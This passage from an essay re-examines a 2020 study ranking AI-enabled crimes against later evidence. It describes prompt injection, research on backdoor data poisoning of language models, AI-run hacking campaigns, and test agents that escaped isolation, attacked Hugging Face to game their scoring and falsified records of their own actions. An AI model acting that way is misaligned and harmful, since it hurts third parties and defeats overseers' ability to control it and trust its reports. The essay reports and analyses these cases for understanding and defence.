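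Europe has seen less violence of this kind. Europol's Innovation Lab identified 2022 as the turning point in organised crime's use of unmanned systems, according to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. Europol also found drone pilots selling their services online, according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, which covers the same report. If criminals are hiring these pilots, they presumably still need humans to fly their drones.

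The study's category is autonomous drones, but the clearest cases all seem to involve drones with a human pilot. Military Times describes the cartels' machines as first-person-view drones, which a person steers using live video from an onboard camera. The main evidence for anything more advanced is the OECD's incident database entry *Mexican Drug Cartels Use AI-Enabled Drones to Escalate Violence* (2025), which describes the cartels' drones as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". But AI wrote that summary, which doesn't make clear what the drones could do by themselves. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future*, a more careful account from early 2026, treats swarms with AI navigation as still to come. There is no firm public case of criminals or terrorists attacking anyone with a drone that chose its own target.

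Attacks with piloted drones cast doubt on the delegates' faith in barriers, since a wall or net works the same way whether a person or an AI is flying the drone. In October 2025 a cartel used drones carrying explosives to attack a state prosecutor's compound in Tijuana. Nobody died, but Brookings describes the site as heavily protected and thinks the attack showed that places people had believed safe were vulnerable. Barriers that can protect a building cannot protect a whole district of farms and villages, and in rural Michoacán the same cartel drove out tens of thousands of people by bombing such areas from the air.

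The delegates probably underrated how hard drones are to stop. Among active defences, jamming can endanger civilian aircraft, and when the American military tested an anti-drone laser near El Paso in early 2026, civilian air traffic stopped for hours. Capturing a drone intact avoids some of these risks but is the most difficult and expensive option.

Drones have also done much more harm than driverless cars, so they should have ranked higher if the study had asked only which machine criminals would use for violence first. But it asked about autonomous drones, and criminals have so far managed well enough with human pilots. Cheap, reliable autonomy could still make matters worse because, as the authors noted, the offender could be far away.

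### Burglar bots

The authors considered a burglar bot easier to achieve than more ambitious robots because it only has to get through a letterbox or cat flap and let a human burglar in. But it would help with only one small, local crime at a time, and a cage behind the letterbox would stop it.

The Daily Mirror nonetheless led its August 2020 report on the study with burglar bots, one of the crimes that worried the delegates least. The choice is understandable, since readers can easily picture a robot coming through a letterbox, while data poisoning takes some explaining.

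The low ranking of burglar bots looks right. No burglary by one seems to have been reported in the six years since. Better AI might make the robots more capable, but it wouldn't increase the value of what's in a house, and someone would still have to bring the robot to the door.

In October 2026 German police confiscated a robot that had groped a 16-year-old girl and were investigating whether young men had been controlling it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). If so, the robot had a human operator, like the cartels' drones. The 2020 list has no entry for sexual harassment by robot, whether autonomous or remotely controlled.

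## Why did disrupting AI-controlled systems rank above data poisoning and automated hacking?

In the eight remaining crimes, which happen mostly inside computers, criminals either attack an AI system or use AI against networks, markets or online services. The delegates thought that disrupting AI-controlled systems, data poisoning and learning-based cyberattacks would all be harmful and profitable, but had some doubt that criminals could carry them out. Only disruption reached the high group, most likely because the delegates also thought it very hard to stop. That offset its weaker achievability in the formula's likelihood sum. The authors don't say how hard the other two would be to stop.

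| Crime | Level | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of stopping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | High | Lower than its other ratings | High |
| Data poisoning | Medium | Potentially high | Potentially high | Low | – |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | High | High | Uncertain | – |
| Market bombing | Medium | High | High | Low | – |
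| Online eviction | Medium | – | Low on its own | – | – |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Below average | Below average | – | – |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Low | Low | Doubtful | High |
| Bias exploitation | Low | – | – | – | – |

### Disrupting AI-controlled systems

The delegates had in mind systems that control power, traffic and food supplies, but "AI-enabled future crime" predicted more targets as AI took over more work in government, business and the home. Organisations often adopt such systems for efficiency and convenience, and give less thought to how well they withstand an attack. They may not notice that a system has become critical infrastructure.

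The authors gave two reasons why defence would be difficult. Complex control systems are hard to secure completely, and AI is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are small, carefully crafted changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a trained model give the wrong answer. Many machine-learning systems have this weakness, and the authors thought perhaps all of them do.

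Achievability was lower because attackers usually need detailed knowledge of the system, or access to it. The paper's technical briefing weakens this argument a little. Researchers at first thought they needed to know a model's inner workings to craft a misleading input, but later found some inputs that fool several models and some that work in the physical world.

AI agents weaken it further. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as searching a company's files or sending its emails, and it often has to read material that outsiders wrote. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in an *AI & LAW* column for the news site iNews24, describes how an agent summarising a client's document might find a hidden sentence telling it to send out the customer list, and treat it as a genuine order. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the attacker in principle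 only has to get a document in front of the agent. The possible damage depends on what the company lets the agent do, so Lee recommends restricting its permissions and not relying on an instruction to ignore outsiders.

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the operation began in June. The hackers compromised two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October they used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' machines. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the attack was new because the victim had AI. He said the other steps were traditional hacking and "none of it required a model".

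The theft partly supports the delegates' view. The hackers were already inside Binance when they used the tool, so they needed access. But they got it by deceiving employees, which is a much more common skill than knowing how to mislead a model. Segal doesn't explain how they made the tool help them, so the case is not evidence of prompt injection. It also wasn't disruption in the study's sense, since the hackers used the AI to reach other computers and apparently weren't trying to make it fail.

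The achievability rating therefore looks too low for agents that read outside material and have broad permissions. It may be about right for the AI that balances a power grid, because an outsider can't simply send it a document. No public case seems to match the study's scenarios of blackouts and food shortages, so the high ranking is still based on the harm such an attack could do.

### Data poisoning

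"AI-enabled future crime" gives two examples of data poisoning, or tampering with the data from which an AI learns. Someone could train an airport X-ray scanner to overlook weapons they plan to smuggle onto a plane, or make an investment adviser give odd recommendations from which they can profit. The more people trust and use a source of data, the more damage poisoning it could do. But according to the paper, trusted sources are also hard to alter and, because so many people use them, closely watched. The delegates therefore rated the crime low for achievability.

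This reasoning doesn't work well for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, and there are too many pages for people to check them all. Even a closely watched source like Wikipedia may be vulnerable. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research arguing that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

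Souly and her co-authors, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, wanted to know how much bad data an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. The intended behaviour was writing gibberish.

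The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. If the number needed stays roughly constant, a bigger dataset offers no extra protection and gives the attacker more places to hide the documents.

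Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned an existing model, which means they trained it further on selected examples, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

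None of this is a complete attack on a commercial model. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the safety training that companies do afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Planting more complicated behaviour might also take more than 250 documents. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

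The experiments also apply less to the X-ray scanner. Its manufacturer would presumably train it on a private collection of labelled scans, which a smuggler would first have to access. The delegates' low achievability rating is still reasonable for private data, but it is too low for models that learn from the open web. Since the delegates considered poisoning potentially harmful and profitable, a higher achievability rating might have moved it into the high group.

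### Learning-based cyberattacks

Cyberattacks used to be either sophisticated and designed for one target, or crude and automated. The researchers thought AI might combine the two by probing many systems at once for their particular weaknesses and then attacking them simultaneously. The delegates were unsure whether criminals could do this.

They seem to have been right to doubt it, at least until recently, judging by research on ordinary cybercriminals. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched more than 15 years of posts from underground forums and chat channels. The paper describes two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the more drastic one, a single person buys a "gang in a box" that automates work now split between several specialists. In the milder one, chatbots that write code let unskilled people take up hacking.

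The researchers found little sign of either. Skilled offenders used AI much as other programmers do, to check for errors or produce routine code. Beginners got little out of it because they could already download ready-made scripts, and they valued other hackers' company as much as their instruction. The safeguards on commercial models also seemed to have some effect.

However, Hughes and colleagues studied the underground and left out states and serious organised crime groups, which provide some of the strongest evidence of AI-run hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the attempted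 break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

Later cases involved even less human help. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out on its own (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). (Ransomware locks up a victim's files or systems until they pay.) In November, Google made a similar claim about Russian-speaking hackers who targeted French websites. Their system monitored security updates to popular software, identified the flaw each update fixed, wrote a program to exploit it, and used that program to attack computers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Sysdig and Google can't both have found the first fully automated attack unless they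 define it differently, but which came first matters less than that two companies independently reported one.

Criminal gangs have also used AI agents for part of their hacking. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen login details and let them work their way through victims' networks.

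Government agencies report the same trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents that November. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Italy's cybersecurity response team directly observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. The Swiss agency adds that agents can run many attacks in parallel and change methods when a defence responds, which is close to the scenario in the UCL study.

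The agents mostly exploit old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and outdated software. The British agency thinks the attacks have changed in speed, persistence and cost. This should make ordinary precautions more valuable, but it also gives companies less time to react. Speed has a drawback for the attackers too, since the tools Google studied left conspicuous traces.

These reports overrepresent the dramatic cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse", WDBO reports. Security companies also have a commercial interest in the threat. The forum research is better evidence of what the average offender was doing, but it came out six months before the rise the British agency describes.

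The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues explain that the underground rarely invents new technology and usually adapts tools that others have developed. According to the Swiss agency, the number of AI attack tools that anyone can access online nearly doubled between October and late November 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many people use the tools, but it makes the "gang in a box" more plausible than it was in March. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI systems, and no longer for technical skill.

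The delegates' doubts were sensible in 2019 but are now out of date. They already thought these attacks were harmful and profitable, so they would probably rate them in the high group today. It is much less certain what share of all hacking these attacks make up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large attack that no person had planned. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent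 six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them.

Many of the agents on the board had exercises that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. After one agent found working login details exposed on the internet, others tried different ways in and shared what they learned. They eventually ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most of those active on the board at the time joined in quickly.

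In their forum research, Hughes and colleagues had dismissed scenarios in which AI systems escape and seize infrastructure as "effectively science fiction", and saw little sign that current language models were heading that way. Four months later, AI agents got around their isolation and broke into another company. The agents were trying to get a better test score and did not try to take over a power grid or a bank. The most extreme scenarios therefore remain hypothetical, but their first step, escaping isolation, has now happened.

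The attack is also good evidence that AI can do what the delegates doubted, since hundreds of agents worked on the same target in parallel and learned from one another. But it doesn't fit the study's categories well. It can't be rated for criminal profit, since there was no criminal, and it is closer to what Maras calls crime by the machine.

### Face recognition, online eviction and market bombing

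Researchers have already tricked face recognition, for example with a passport photo that blends several faces so that more than one person can use it. The delegates rated the harm and profit from this crime below average because they expected it to lead mostly to small crimes. Tricking face recognition must therefore have scored below zero, so the medium group includes some crimes that ranked below the list's average. The rating may also depend on how the study divided the crimes, because it counted deepfakes that get criminals into secure systems under its top-ranked crime.

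An attacker might evict someone from an online service by forging activity that breaks the site's rules, so that the site bans the victim. AI could tailor this to each person and repeat it on a large scale. The delegates saw little profit in eviction by itself and worried about it more as an addition to other crimes, such as extortion. Ransomware already makes money by locking victims out of their files, so the low profit rating depends on treating the lockout and the ransom demand as separate crimes.

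In market bombing, an attacker might use AI to find damaging patterns of trades by trial and error in a simulated market. The delegates rated harm and profit high but achievability low, because markets are extremely hard to simulate accurately and trading on the scale required takes a great deal of money. Better AI may help with the simulation, but the attacker would still need the money.

### Evading AI detection and bias exploitation

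The delegates were not convinced that criminals could hide evidence from investigators' AI tools, partly because an offender might need to know too much about the system. They also found the crime too vaguely defined to rate highly for harm or profit. The agents in the Hugging Face case also knew too little about the system they were trying to fool. They tried to falsify records of their own actions because they thought the automatic scorer would check them, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had misunderstood how the scorer worked. About 7% of the records examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

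Bias exploitation, which the study placed in its lowest group, includes pushing a product up Google's rankings or steering YouTube viewers towards propaganda. The authors pointed out that this was already widespread and often legal, but they expected AI to make it easier to do and harder to counter. They seem to have been right, and bias exploitation was among the first crimes that AI clearly changed. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had mainly affected the cybercrime underground in areas that offenders had already automated heavily, including fraudulent manipulation of search results, social media bots and some romance scams.
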